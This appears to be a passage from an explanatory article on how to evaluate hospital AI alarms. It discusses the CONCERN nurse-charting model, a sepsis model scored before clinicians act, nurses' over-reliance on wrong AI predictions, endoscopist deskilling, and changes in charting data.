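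Despite these doubts, the evidence for CONCERN is much stronger than for most hospital AI systems. A hospital that adopts it should expect more demand for beds. Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial for the medical paper summary service JournalFeed, advises hospitals to expand intensive care before adopting it.

The trial is weaker evidence about intuition because the usual-care units had no new icon. Any coloured symbol that prompted a team to talk about a patient might have produced part of the benefit. A third group of units, with an identical icon based only on vital signs and blood tests, would have shown how much the nurses' behaviour contributed.

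### What the nurses' charting adds

Nobody has run that trial, but Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on past records in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*. They trained models to predict cardiac arrest or death 12 hours ahead from clinical data such as vital signs, from nurses' charting patterns, or from both. They scored the models with the F-measure, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (another name for sensitivity):

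F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F-measure is low if either precision or recall is low. If 20 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, a model that raises an alarm for everyone has a recall of 100% but a precision of only 2%, so its F-measure is 0.04. A model that raises no alarms has a recall of 0%, and its F-measure is 0.

The last column of the table applies the results to this hypothetical ward, assuming each model catches 10 of the 20 patients.

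| Inputs | F-measure | Alarms raised to catch 10 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical data | 0.16 | 105 |
| Nurses' charting patterns | 0.19 | 85 |
| Both | 0.25 | 60 |

Charting patterns predicted at least as well as the clinical data, and combining them did clearly better than either alone. The result is more convincing because death and cardiac arrest, unlike transfers to intensive care, are not decisions that a nurse can influence by raising the alarm. All three scores are still low. Even the combined model would give five false alarms for every correct one in this example, and the F-measure treats precision and recall as equally important, which a hospital may not.

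As in other tests of what experts add, the charting patterns might add less to a stronger model. The patterns may also have more than one cause. A nurse may check a patient every hour because she is worried, or because a doctor who is already worried ordered it. In the second case, the pattern still predicts deterioration, but the doctor would learn nothing new from an alarm based on it.

### Alarms that come after the doctor

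A widely used sepsis alarm seems to have had this problem. The alarm uses a model developed by Epic, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals. The model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis every 20 minutes, and its inputs include orders for antibiotics. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested it on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. About 4.9% of the patients developed sepsis.

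The researchers scored the same model three times on the same patients, and each time discarded more of its later predictions. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis) as a sign that clinicians had recognised the problem.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
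|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

On the last measure, the model was no better than choosing patients at random. The second row is a flawed test of early warning because clinicians had already ordered one of the tests or treatments before the criteria were met in 85% of the sepsis cases. Of the four kinds of order, blood cultures had the largest effect. When Kamran and colleagues kept only predictions made before a culture, the AUC dropped to 0.53.

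A model can also do worse early in a stay because it has less data. To separate the two explanations, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so clinicians' orders probably explain only part of the fall in Epic's model.

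The scoring method may explain some of the rest. The study used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria about 5 hours after admission, whereas the others stayed for a median of 86 hours. If the study counted the whole stay for patients without sepsis, as the paper seems to imply, those patients had far longer to reach a high score. With a new score every 20 minutes, a model that produced random numbers would rank the typical patient with sepsis above the typical patient without it only about 5% of the time. Real scores change slowly, so the distortion would be much smaller, but it could explain why the AUC fell slightly below 0.5.

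An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had published findings that it benefited patients. Both findings could be true, because a doctor who orders a lactate test may still be undecided about antibiotics, and an alarm at that point could bring treatment forward. But Kamran and colleagues found an AUC of 0.55 when they counted only predictions up to the first order for antibiotics or fluids, which suggests that the model could have provided little of this benefit at their hospital. Epic has since revised the model, so these figures describe an older version.

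More recent work suggests that the usual definition of sepsis onset sets it too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a standard definition that many developers use to label training data. The clinicians may have been quicker to suspect sepsis in a survey than on a busy ward, but a model that gives five hours' warning of Sepsis-3 could easily alert a doctor two hours after they would have started antibiotics.

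### Scoring predictions before anyone acts

Kamran's method gives evaluators a check that they can run on any past records. With a correction for the length of stay, it has four steps:

1. List every action that shows that someone suspected the condition, including tests as well as treatments.
2. Find the first such action for each patient, and discard all inputs and predictions from that moment on.
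3. Compare each ill patient with patients who had been in hospital for the same number of hours and were not ill.
4. Report how accurate the remaining predictions are, how many ill patients are left in the test, and how far ahead of the first action the alarms came.

A model's performance on patients whom clinicians were slow to recognise should be scored separately. In Michigan, 573 patients with sepsis met the criteria before anyone had ordered one of the listed tests or treatments, and 228 of them never had such an order. An alarm could have made the most difference for these patients. A model that does badly on average might still be worth having if it found many of them.

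In this test, the cut-off for an alarm should be the first response by the people it is meant for, whether doctors or nurses. CONCERN is meant to alert doctors to a nurse's suspicions, which they may not know about yet. It would fail by design if an evaluator counted the nurse's extra blood pressure check as the first action. A hospital that shows the same icon to doctors and nurses needs to report results for both cut-offs.

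### Nurses with an AI that is sometimes wrong

An alarm that comes early enough can still do harm if it is wrong and people believe it. Evaluators rarely see this in a trial like CONCERN's because they can't deliberately show a false score for a real patient, which they can do for a simulated one.

*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports a study of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant monitored ten historical patients remotely and rated their concern about each from 0 to 10. Participants performed well if they rated their concern high for patients who were about to have an emergency and low for the others. All participants had the patients' vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. Depending on the condition, they worked without AI, with an AI's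 percentage estimate of the risk, with AI annotations that pointed out relevant data, or with both.

The researchers chose cases in which the AI's predictions ranged from very accurate to badly wrong. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%. When the prediction was most wrong, they performed more than 100% worse than without it. The annotations did little to protect participants from wrong predictions, even when the annotations didn't support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away".

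An average over ordinary cases would hide this. If an AI improved performance by 55% in 19 cases out of 20 and worsened it by 100% in the other, the average would still be an improvement of about 47%. Morey and colleagues therefore propose that evaluators should, at a minimum, measure how people and AI perform together and include challenging cases in which the AI does well, moderately and badly. The experiment can't show how often the AI would mislead nurses on a real ward, because the researchers picked the cases. Nearly all the participants were students, and none could look at the patient. Darlene could see Melissa, so she might have resisted a reassuring score.

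Other recent experiments partly support this hope. One, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, found that clinicians resisted wrong AI advice better than other users did, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. The AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle but worse when an image had atypical features. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that the people who deferred most to the AI were also the worst at the task without it. An AI might help these people most, but they are also the least able to notice its mistakes.

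*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 111 medical students, found that misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly raise it. In the *Nature Medicine* study, people relied more on the AI if they saw its explanation before forming their own view. A hospital could ask nurses to record how concerned they are about a patient before they see the AI's estimate. This might reduce over-reliance, and would also give the evaluator an expert's rating that the AI had not directly influenced.

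In *Four Aspirations for Evaluating AI-Infused Technologies*, an April 2026 review, Morey, Jalaeian and colleagues discuss 11 choices evaluators must make. From the perspective of naturalistic decision-making and cognitive systems engineering, which studies people and machines as a single system, they argue that evaluations should be integrated, naturalistic, grounded and pattern-centred.

An integrated evaluation of a sepsis alarm would test the nurses, the doctors and the alarm together, since an accurate alarm is useless if the doctor dismisses it. To make the test naturalistic, the evaluator would use experienced staff who have several patients, interruptions and incomplete information. To ground it, the evaluator would base the cases and measures on the ward's actual work, for instance by first interviewing nurses about past incidents. A pattern-centred analysis would look beyond the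 average for the kinds of case in which the alarm helps or harms, such as infants whose temperature falls slowly.

These aims are hard to meet in one study. The CONCERN trial tested real teams on real wards, but its main result is an average over all patients. Morey's simulation showed what happens when the AI is wrong, but was less realistic. A hospital could first run a simulation to find the dangerous kinds of cases, then watch for them in the trial.

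### Whether clinicians lose skill

Comparing AI with experts assumes that the experts will stay as good as they were. The best-known evidence that they may not comes from four Polish endoscopy centres that started using AI to mark possible polyps on the video during colonoscopy. After the AI was introduced, the date of a patient's examination determined whether the doctor had its help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked at what happened to the examinations done without AI.

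In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed. The study's critics pointed to the workload. Counting those done with AI, the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. The patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed. Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill learned over thousands of examinations.

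The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, because they had grown used to its marks. That would be just as bad for the patient, but probably easier to reverse. A centre could test this by turning the AI off for several weeks and checking whether detection recovers. If it recovers within days, the doctors hadn't lost the ability to recognise an adenoma.

Whatever the cause, the study shows that an AI system can look better than it is when doctors' unaided performance has fallen. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI, compared with 22.4% without it in the same months and 28.4% before the AI was introduced. An evaluator who began collecting data after the introduction would have concluded that the AI helped. Hospitals therefore need to measure their experts' unaided performance before they introduce a system, and keep measuring it on a random sample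 of cases afterwards. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments on such long-term effects.

### When the charting changes

A second weakness of systems such as CONCERN is that they depend on nurses continuing to chart as they did when the developers trained the model. According to Rossetti's supplement, the developers originally planned to update the model every three months in case nurses charted differently once an algorithm was using their entries. An interim check at the first health system showed no need for an update, so the same version ran throughout the trial. This is reassuring about the first year of use, but less so about a hospital where staff have used the icon for five years.

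The system could change how nurses chart. A nurse who sees a red icon may check the patient more often, which adds entries and helps keep the icon red even if the patient is improving. A nurse who learns how the system works may add entries to get a doctor's attention. That might be a sensible use of the system, but the entries would then mean something different. Another nurse may ignore her doubts and skip an extra check because the icon is green, as Morey's participants disregarded other data because of the red bar. The system would then lack the entries it needed to turn the icon yellow.

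Automation could remove this signal even if nurses' concern about their patients stays the same. Suppose nurses record blood pressure 4 times a day for most patients and 12 times for one who worries them. If the hospital's monitors start saving a reading to the record every 15 minutes, every patient will have 96 entries a day. Even if nurses still add the 8 extra checks by hand, the patient who worries them will have 104 entries, about 8% more than the others instead of three times as many.

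The hospital could preserve the difference by labelling each entry as manual or automatic and counting only the manual ones. This works only while nurses still have a reason to check by hand. In *The Golden Rule for AI Model Inputs of Nurse-Generated Data*, Rossetti, Lee and colleagues (2026) note that records increasingly include data from monitors and from ambient listening software, which turns bedside speech into notes. They warn developers not to assume that nursing data stay consistent over time or between hospitals. Some hospitals ask nurses to chart only abnormal findings, while others require them to confirm normal ones too, so the same number of entries can reflect very different levels of concern.

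No published study seems to have measured how much accuracy CONCERN loses when charting becomes automatic. A hospital can estimate the loss before connecting the monitors by adding simulated automatic readings to old records and running the model again. Ambient listening might make up for some of the loss. If Darlene had told Linda that the baby "just looked funny" within range of a microphone, the remark could have entered the record before anyone wrote a note. This would depend on nurses voicing their worries, and some may speak less freely once they know they are being recorded.

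Retraining the model on newer records can introduce another error. If the icon works, doctors treat many patients with a red icon in time, and those patients recover. The newer records then show extra checks followed by recovery, so a model trained on them learns not to associate the checks with danger. Developers can avoid this by retraining on records from units that do not display the icon, such as those still waiting for it in a staggered rollout. Once every unit displays the icon, the hospital would have to hide it for some patients at random to get such records, which is hard to justify if the icon saves lives.
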